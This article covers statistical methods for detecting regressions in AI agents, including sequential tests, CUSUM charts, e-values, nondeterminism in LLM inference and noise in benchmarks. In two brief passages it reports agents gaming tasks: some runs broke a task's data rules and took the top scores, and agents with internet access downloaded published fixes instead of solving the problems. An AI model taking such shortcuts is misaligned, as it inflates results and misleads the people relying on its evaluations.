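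Wald calculates the average length of the test by dividing the average final score by the average change per run. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the score changes by an average of 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693, or about −0.037 per run. The score finishes at −2.25 in 95% of tests and at +2.89 in the other 5%, for an average of −1.99, so the test takes about 54 runs on average. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the score rises by an average of 0.044 per run and finishes at an average of 2.38, which also takes about 54 runs. These figures ignore the small amount by which the last run can overshoot the boundary. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100 with the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer runs on average, whether the agent succeeds 90% or 80% of the time.

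For the same example, Bhardwaj reports 52 runs for the healthy agent and 34 for the regressed one. The first figure is about right, but the paper's equation gives 54 for the second, not 34. Testing a regressed agent this way therefore saves about half the runs, not the 69% stated in the paper.

The boundaries assume that the true success probability is one of the two values. If it is 71%, the test ends sooner, after about 25 runs. If it lies between 80% and 90%, the test takes longer, as Anderson pointed out in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1960). A team may therefore need the most runs when it cares least about the verdict. At about 85.5%, the score has no tendency to move either way, so the test lasts about 80 runs on average and reports a regression 44% of the time.

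Eighty runs is still fewer than 100, but the advantage can disappear when a team wants lower error rates. With both error rates at 0.1%, the sequential test averages about 580 runs at 85.5%, while a test of fixed size needs about 470. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) gives the same general warning. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) provides code for pass/fail tests that minimize the worst-case average number of runs. A team can also cap the number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the score is still between the boundaries, though some regressions that would have been detected with more runs will then be missed.

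Wald's test as described here compares one agent with a known standard. To compare two versions on the same tasks, a team can apply it to the flips, the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If 11% of tasks are flips and the new version is worse by five points, it fails about 73% of the flips, whereas it would fail about 50% if the versions were equally good. A sequential test to distinguish these two rates needs about 200 tasks on average if the new version is worse and about 160 if the versions are equally good, compared with 377 for the fixed-size paired test. The tasks have to come in random order. If the early tasks all involve a tool that the edit broke, the test may stop before it reaches the tasks that the edit improved.

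### Methods that allow a team to stop at any time

A team may also want to stop because the money has run out, or to add runs after a borderline result. Anytime-valid methods keep the false alarm rate below α whatever the reason for stopping.

A test that allows a team to check results after every run can be understood as a series of bets against the claim that the agent still succeeds at least 90% of the time. The bettor starts with $1. Each failure doubles the money, and each success multiplies it by 8/9. If the agent succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If it succeeds more often, the bet loses money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that when bets are fair or losing, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. A team can therefore check the total after every run and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most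 a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The money at any moment is an e-value, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) explains that one divided by the money, capped at 1, is a p-value that stays valid each time the team checks the results. The average of two e-values is also an e-value, so a team can split its dollar among several bets.

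Splitting helps because a single bet can be designed for a different size of fall from the one that happened. The multipliers 2 and 0.889, the same ratios as in Wald's test, suit a fall to 80%. If the agent has fallen only to 87%, the money tends to shrink over many runs, so this bet may never raise an alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes this weakness in bets that fix the size of the fall in advance, and also tries a version that sets each bet from the results so far.

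The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a range that a team can update after every run. The team runs separate bets against each possible success probability, and the range contains every value whose bets have not yet reached $20. The true value stays in the range after every run with probability at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one sample size chosen in advance. Howard, Ramdas, McAuliffe and Sekhon published a general theory of confidence sequences in 2021, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the betting method. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) traces the modern e-value to Vovk and Wang and to Grünwald and colleagues.

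The freedom to check results at any time makes the range wider. For normally distributed data, a standard confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval at its most favorable sample size, and even wider at other sizes. A team would need about 2.4 times as many runs to get the same width. A team that knows it will check exactly five times needs fewer runs with Pocock's correction.

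Several papers in 2026 applied these methods to language models. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for a new model's score on a fixed set of questions and use earlier models' records to choose which question to ask next. On some datasets, choosing at random did better than their more elaborate rules. *CELEUS* (2026) also uses bets to bound a model's score on a fixed pool.

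*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, the closest application to regression testing, which is designed for programs that edit themselves. In each round, the program proposes several new versions of itself, and BranchCert decides whether any of them beats the current version by a required margin. It can also require that a new version does no worse on a set of control tasks. All versions go through the tasks in the same random order, so the current version runs only once on each task. BranchCert uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the differences between versions and bets only on the errors in those predictions, so a poor prediction requires extra runs but does not invalidate the verdict. In six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt, BranchCert decided every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average,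 with no wrong verdicts. A method that assumed the worst about every unread score needed 39.9%.

BranchCert's guarantee covers a table with one recorded run for each version and task. Repeating the runs would give a different table, so a verdict that is correct for the table can still be wrong about the versions' success probabilities.

### The cumulative sum chart

An agent in production may work well for months before it gets worse, and a test that has been running since the first day will be slow to detect the decline. Suppose a team bets that its ticket agent has fallen from 93% to 71%. While the agent is healthy, the logarithm of the money falls by about 0.15 per run. After 1,000 healthy runs, it would take almost 700 runs at 71% to bring the bet back to $1. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes the same loss in tests that begin too early, and addresses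 it by starting new tests along the way.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + s_t)

Here C_t is the score after run t, and s_t is the logarithm of the same kind of ratio as in Wald's test. For a fall from 93% to 71%, a failure adds ln(0.29/0.07) = 1.42 and a success adds ln(0.71/0.93) = −0.27, so six successes are enough to cancel one failure. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the score equals the largest total of s_t over all possible starting points, so the team doesn't need to know when the change happened. Machine-learning researchers usually call this method the Page-Hinkley test, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025).

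With an alarm level of 7, five failures in a row set off the alarm. If the success rate falls to 71%, the score rises by about 0.22 per run, so detection takes roughly 32 runs. A chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the usual measure is the average number of runs between false alarms. A standard bound gives an average of at least e⁷, or about 1,100 runs, but the bound is loose, and a closer approximation gives more than 10,000.

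| Alarm level | Runs to detect a fall to 71% | Guaranteed average runs between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 150 |
| 7 | 32 | 1,100 |
| 9 | 41 | 8,100 |
| 11 | 50 | 60,000 |

Raising the alarm level by one delays detection by about 4.5 runs and multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by 2.7. If the agent handles 1,000 tickets a day, level 7 guarantees only about a day between false alarms. Level 11 is a better choice because it guarantees two months and delays detection by only 18 more tickets.

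Smaller drops take many more runs to detect. The chart above tends to rise only if the success probability falls below about 84%, so it could miss a fall to 88% for a very long time. In a chart designed to detect a fall to 88%, each failure adds 0.54 and each success subtracts 0.055. With the alarm level set at 7, this chart needs about 440 runs to detect that fall and about 60 to detect a fall to 71%. A team can run both charts at once, but doing so halves the guaranteed time between false alarms.

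The guarantee also depends on an accurate baseline. If the team believes its agent succeeds 93% of the time but the true figure is 91%, the guaranteed average at level 7 drops from 1,100 runs to about 160. An estimate from 100 runs is too rough, since 93 successes give a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%.

### Slow drift, changing tasks, late grades and dependent runs

If an agent loses one percentage point every 100 runs, the chart for a fall to 88% starts to trend upward after about 230 runs, and the chart for a fall to 71% only after about 900. Teams sometimes update the baseline to keep up with legitimate changes, but an agent that loses a point a month will then look nearly unchanged every month. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that fixed baselines flag legitimate change and that moving baselines can absorb a gradual decline. A team that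 wants to find slow regressions should keep the baseline of the last version it deliberately approved.

Even a fixed baseline fails if the decline has already begun when the team measures it. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the decline in long dialogues began with the first turn. In separate tests with this early decline removed, a CUSUM rule developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in one and 1 of 18 in the other within 33 turns. A threshold on a score that needs no labels detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable dialogues. A team that switches models should therefore recalibrate its alarm threshold.

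A change in the task mix can also set off the alarm. For example, if the ticket agent routes 95% of billing questions correctly but only 60% of technical ones, its overall accuracy falls when the share of technical questions rises. The chart can allow for this by scoring each ticket against the baseline for its type. Suppose the team wants to detect a doubling in the odds of failure. A failed billing ticket then adds 0.64 to the score and a successful one subtracts 0.05, while a failed technical ticket adds 0.36 and a successful one subtracts 0.34. The bound on false alarms now holds for any mix of the two types, as long as tickets within each type do not get harder.

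The grade for a task often arrives some time after the agent finishes it. Pocock discussed the same problem in trials where tumours take weeks to respond, and suggested giving every patient a fixed period, such as three months, before counting the result. Similarly, a team can wait a fixed period, for example seven days, to see whether a customer reopens a ticket, and then score the tickets in the order the agent handled them. If the team scores results as they arrive, complaints will usually come in before successes, and the agent will look worse than it is. Waiting adds seven days to the detection delay, however quickly the chart detects a change.

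Missing grades cause a similar bias. If every failure gets a grade but only half of the successes do, an agent that succeeds 93% of the time appears to succeed 87% of the time. To avoid this, the team can choose at random which runs to grade before it knows how they went. If it grades one run in ten, a delay of 32 graded runs means a delay of 320 runs in total. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) runs a CUSUM on an estimate of the model's error instead of on grades. The method's guarantee against false alarms weakens if the bias in that estimate shifts after calibration, and disappears if the shift is too large.

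The bound on false alarms assumes that runs are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that they seldom are in deployed systems, because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. Suppose tickets arrive in groups of five near-copies that always succeed or fail together, and 7% of the groups fail. One failed group adds 7.1 to the score, which is enough to set off an alarm at level 7, so a healthy agent raises a false alarm about every 14 groups, or 71 tickets. A team can avoid this by giving each group a single score, much as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* bets on whole independent episodes. Detection then takes about 32 groups, or 160 tickets.

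## How much results vary when nothing has been changed

All of these tests compare a suspected regression with the variation that occurs by chance. Researchers measure that variation by rerunning an unchanged agent many times.

### Repeated runs of the same agent

The largest such experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues that an agent must fix so that the project's own tests pass. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, combined three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2) with two kinds of orchestration (nano-agent and R2E-Gym) and tested each combination at two temperatures. Each of the twelve resulting agents made ten sweeps of the benchmark, a sweep being one run on each of the 500 tasks, which came to 60,000 runs. Model, orchestration and temperature stayed the same across an agent's ten sweeps,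 but its best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Four of the twelve agents did as follows:

| Agent | Temperature | Average | Worst sweep | Best sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

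The median standard deviation between sweeps was 1.5 points, so the difference between two sweeps has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A team that ran one sweep before a harmless edit and one after it would see a fall of at least two points about 17% of the time, and of at least three points about 8%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs nine sweeps per version, or 4,500 runs, to detect a true two-point difference with 80% power. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 sweeps per version.

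Individual tasks vary much more than the average does. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym passed 34.4% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across sweeps. If each task's result varies independently, two sweeps by this unchanged agent would disagree on about 22% of tasks. At that rate, a paired comparison with one sweep per version has a 90% chance of detecting a drop only if it is about six points or more. Devstral 2 with nano-agent passed 63.5% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies disagreement on about 12% of tasks.

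*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examines a single task in more depth. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of agent software and model made 52 runs each with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When agents were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

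Almost none of this variation came from the scoring, since retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002. Some may have come from the model providers. The researchers fixed the model names and the agent software, but they note that users of a hosted model can't hold the endpoint constant. Ten of the 312 runs also broke the task's rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. If a baseline included such a run, the next version would look worse.

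These experiments show how often chance variation can look like a regression on particular benchmarks, not in deployment. Both used coding tasks and open-weight models. Tasks that an agent almost always passes or almost always fails add very little variation, so results on a team's own suite may vary much less than on SWE-bench Verified, or more if most of its tasks are borderline. Most production tasks also arrive only once, so the team can't tell whether a result reflects chance or the task's difficulty without rerunning it.

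### Random sampling, rounding and shared servers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a fixed seed makes it draw the same random numbers on every run. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed gives repeatable text only if the model computes the same probabilities each time, and often it doesn't.

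The reason is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three decimal digits.

Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, say that results can depend on the order in which a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, executes its many parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes this explanation and rejects it as the main cause. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave an identical answer each time. It points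 instead to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to illustrate how batch size can affect results. When a request arrives alone, the software splits the sum between two of the GPU's processors, since some would otherwise be idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each processor handles whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in order. The two results can differ in their last digits. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, which a team can't see or control.

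Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Such a switch is more likely in a longer text. If each token has probability p of switching, the probability of at least one switch in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures how close the ties were and how far a change of GPU shifted them. Values in the middle of the measured range give a p of roughly 0.3%, so two texts would differ within 300 tokens 61% of the time and within 1,000 tokens 96% of the time.

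Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to code that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

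This fix slows the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the lab's first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. On larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order code of this kind cut the tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%. Their own method keeps most of the faster code and controls the size of each batch instead. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the fixed-order code. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that requires determinism can slow its whole batch by 56%, which may be why few live services offer it.

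Changing the hardware alters a model's output more often than changing the batch does. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, using three types of GPU with the same software. At least two GPU types produced different texts on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. On a single type of GPU, changing only the batch altered 6% to 25% of texts in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and none in the other two.

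Accuracy varies less than the text itself, because different texts often get the same mark. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a set of 30 competition problems but only 1.04 points on a set of 500. On the smaller set, 9.15 points is fewer than three problems, so part of the variation reflects the small test. Models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than two points on the same 30 problems. Using 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, almost eliminated the spread on those problems but doubled memory use and running time.

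### What temperature zero and fixed seeds guarantee

Temperature zero gives the same text every time if the model, prompt, hardware, serving software and batch sizes are all the same. Under the same conditions, a fixed seed makes text repeatable at higher temperatures, provided that the server ties the random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch. The deterministic system that Zhao and colleagues built may still produce different text after a change of GPU type, number format or low-level software. Tool results can also vary between runs, because none of these methods controls what a tool returns.

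The prompt can also change without anybody editing it. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for the model Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the text produced for up to 37.6% of problems. This looked like an effect of the hardware until they held the date constant.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of agents' results on SWE-bench Verified for any of the six combinations of model and orchestration, and for some the standard deviation rose. It also made one agent much worse: DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent passed 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A team that used temperature zero only for testing could therefore measure a worse agent than the one it ships, without reducing the noise in its results.

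Even if an agent were perfectly deterministic, chance would still affect a comparison between two versions. Any edit to a prompt slightly changes the probabilities of later tokens. Where two tokens were almost equally likely, the agent will sometimes switch from one to the other, so some marks will flip even if the edit is harmless. Kübler and colleagues note that marks often flip even when nobody has altered the model. Determinism is still useful for replaying a failure. It also lets a team that runs its own servers check for hidden changes, because if last week's request now produces different text, something in the system has changed.

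### How an early difference changes the rest of a run

Two runs of an unchanged agent on the same task usually start to differ almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the median position of the first different token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. After that token, each run continues from different text, so the two may call different tools and get different results.

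In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

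The example shows how a trivial difference can grow, but an early split can't by itself explain why two runs end differently, because nearly all pairs of runs split early, including those that end with the same mark. The outcome also depends on whether later steps correct a bad start. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more but did not test this.

Agents that work in business software show similar variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got very different scores in three runs of the same task, handling an employee's grievance. It attributes such differences to each action affecting the options at later steps. By contrast, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of an expense claim task, which suggests a consistent fault, although three runs are too few to be sure.

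### Machines, time limits and live tools

A coding agent installs packages and runs programs, so its success also depends on the machine it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the Claude model, orchestration and tasks the same and varied only the memory and processing power available. The strictest of six settings shut down a task's environment as soon as the task exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. Removing the limits raised the success rate by six percentage points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%.

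Fewer crashes explain only part of the improvement. When Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but success did not change detectably, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that setting and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost four points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any code. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points in a test with ten runs on each of 227 problems.

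Unlike sampling noise, a difference in resources doesn't average out over more runs. A comparison is fair if both versions run under the same limits. But if a team moves its tests to smaller machines between versions, the score may drop by several points even though the agent hasn't changed. Conversely, if a new version needs more memory than production allows, it will fail more often there, but tests on machines with enough memory will miss the regression.

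Time limits have a similar effect, because a slow response from the model's server leaves the agent less time to finish. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but they have not measured this. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. They also require new runs whenever a task's resources, tools or data change, because older scores are then no longer comparable.

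Live websites and tools can fail briefly, which adds noise, or change permanently, which makes an old baseline invalid. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) lists such permanent changes among several kinds of defect that build up in benchmarks after release. It reports defects of some kind in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

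### Average success and consistency

Researchers use two measures to describe how consistently an agent succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success probability. If an agent has succeeded in c of m recorded runs of a task, the unbiased estimates are

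pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. It solved about 16% of tasks in all five attempts, failed about 47% in all five and got mixed results on the remaining 37%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because many tasks were consistently easy or consistently too hard for it.

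An agent's average pass rate can stay steady even when the tasks it solves vary from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports pass rates between 17.3% and 18.7% across six runs with GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

Pass@k suits a system that can retry and has a reliable way to recognise a correct result. Pass^k suits recurring work where every attempt has to succeed. If an agent always passes the same eight tasks in ten and always fails the other two, its average and its pass^5 are both 80%. If an edit made it succeed 80% of the time on every task, its average would stay the same but its pass^5 would fall to 33%. This would not count as a regression on the average, but customers who had relied on the eight dependable tasks would notice them failing about one time in five.

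## What experiments with a known change have found

Kübler and colleagues tried out their paired test on models that they had altered in known ways. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, and then ran ten altered versions on the same questions. Four of the alterations should not affect accuracy: repeating the run, switching the serving software, using one GPU instead of eight, and using an older type of GPU. The other six compressed the model by storing numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but can cost accuracy. Five of the ten did as follows:

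| Version | Change in accuracy | Answers that flipped | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | +0.02 points | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | 0.63 |
| Older GPU | +0.14 points | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model | +0.04 points | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention cache | −0.79 points | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit model | −1.73 points | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

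The four harmless changes flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of answers, about equally from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out a solution, and they changed 6.6% of the marks on that benchmark. No marks changed on the four benchmarks where the software only compares the probabilities of the listed answers. An agent writes much more text than a MATH solution, so its flip rate will probably be higher than 1.3%.

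The 8-bit model and the 8-bit attention cache (the stored results of the model's work on earlier words) flipped almost the same number of answers, but only the cache made the model worse, because its flips were mostly from right to wrong. Dutta and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a flip rate of 5% or more indicates damage. That rule would have rejected both changes, while the common habit of ignoring drops of up to two points would have accepted both. The pattern is even clearer in two compressed versions of the larger Llama-3.3 70B. One flipped 847 answers and the other 848, but the first lost 0.61 points (p = 0.000013) and the second 0.29 (p = 0.025).

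The result for an 8B version with 8-bit weights is harder to interpret. It lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test was not significant. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right, so the other two tests gave p-values just above 0.01. Kübler and colleagues count a version as degraded if any of the three tests is significant, which allows a false alarm rate of up to 15% per version. With ten versions of one model, an alarm like this could easily be due to chance.

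Another alarm was real, but the intended change may not have caused it. The 4-bit version of the 70B model fell from 57% to 18%. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked it in different serving software, the drop was much smaller, so they suspect a bug in the original software. A team that switches models often switches serving software too, and a p-value doesn't show which change caused the drop.

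These experiments tested single questions rather than agents, and used far more questions than any team has agent tasks. If 9% of answers change between right and wrong after the change, detecting a 0.79-percentage-point drop in accuracy with 90% power takes about 12,400 questions.

### Leaving out tasks that never flip

The proposal to drop tasks that are unlikely to flip comes with an experiment of its own. Kübler and colleagues ran the unchanged 8B model ten times at temperature 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. On 5,604 of them it got the same mark every time. They then checked how many of the flips caused by compression fell on the other questions. For the 4-bit model, 2,116 of 2,472 did, and for the 8-bit cache, 1,662 of 1,864. Trimming thus removed nearly half of the questions but only 11% to 14% of the flips. (The paper gives the size of the trimmed set as 6,807, but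 subtraction gives 6,428.)

If the discarded questions never flipped, trimming would not weaken the test. Halving the suite would double both the measured drop δ and the flip rate f, so Nδ²/f, which determines the test's power, would stay the same. Losing 14% of the flips reduces the test statistic by about 7% if the lost flips lean the same way as the rest, which is a small loss for halving the cost of running the suite.

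For agents, the risk is that a suite trimmed by this method will miss an edit that breaks tasks they used to pass every time. Suppose an agent always passes 100 of its 200 tasks, and an edit to a refund tool makes it fail ten of those every time. The trimmed suite contains none of the ten. If the team keeps a random 20 of the 100 reliable tasks in each test, it has a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. A failure on a task with a long record of passes is a good reason to rerun that task. Tasks that the agent always fails are safer to drop because they can't get worse, but the team will then miss any that the edit fixes.

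### Upgrades that raise the average and break old cases

The change in the pass rate is the share of tasks that a new version fixes minus the share that it breaks. An upgrade that fixes ten tasks in a hundred and breaks six raises the pass rate by four points, but users who relied on those six will see a regression. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that goes from right to wrong. Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image classifiers in 2021, and Xie and colleagues extended the work to language models the same year. In 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter between model versions to reduce negative flips.

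Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined upgrades of small open-weight models, such as from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. In each of the five main pairs, the new model scored higher, by 4 to 20 points on average, but failed some cases that the old model had got right. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old model answered "blue whale", which the benchmark marks as right, and its successor answered "howler monkey". On the HumanEval programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed between 10 and 17 of those.

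On multiple-choice questions, the cases that break when the model changes are largely those the old model was unsure about, but this pattern is weaker for programming problems. Sheng and Lu measured how well the old model's low confidence predicted which cases would break, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, a programming test, so some of the broken programming problems were ones the old model had solved with confidence.

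They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one of the upgrades, this caught 29% of the negative flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases they describe, it caught a similar share or more but gave no clear net gain, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The method compares the models' internal probabilities, which providers of closed models usually don't expose in full.

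Some apparent breakage in agents is due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified and reran them with nothing changed. The median rerun flipped the result on 13% of tasks, and the median change of model flipped it on 26%. A team that reran an unchanged agent on these 45 tasks would therefore see about six flips, about three of them negative (from pass to fail). A negative flip counts as breakage only if it recurs when both versions run the task again. Cacioli (2026) made a similar argument for single questions and proposed a measure based on repeated samples from each version.

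Grouping related tasks also helps detect regressions. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an argument by Ma and colleagues that single cases are too fine a unit for tracking regressions and the overall average is too coarse. It looks for groups of related cases on which the model does uniformly well or uniformly badly. If an upgrade breaks six of eight refund tasks, that is much stronger evidence of a regression than six failures scattered over a large suite.

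### Changing the orchestration around the same model

Orchestration changes more often than any other part of an agent. Liu and Han note that popular coding products release more than two versions a day. In their main experiment, they kept the model fixed and swapped the whole orchestration between Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. The agents had no internet access. Liu and Han discarded early runs that allowed it because the agent had downloaded the published fix in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

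On the 45 hard tasks, swapping the orchestration changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a swap as after a rerun. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons between two products on the same model showed only a small difference, with a 90% interval within ±5 points. No product was best for all models.

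Some combinations did have large effects. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode passed 70% of the larger set, while the other two products passed 78% and 79%. The likely reason is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when the limit cut off a response, which happened in 52 attempts. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response. Of those, 33 failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit on the 73 tasks where responses had been cut off, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The p-value was 0.076, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

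With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same product, OpenCode, passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. That lead of 14 percentage points was the largest gap in 21 such comparisons, so the true lead is probably smaller. On the larger set of tasks, the two were less than two points apart.

The experiment also produced a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in each product on the larger set. In the first run, the three products were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, with a p-value of 0.024 after correction for multiple tests, so a team that had done only that run would have reported a regression. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

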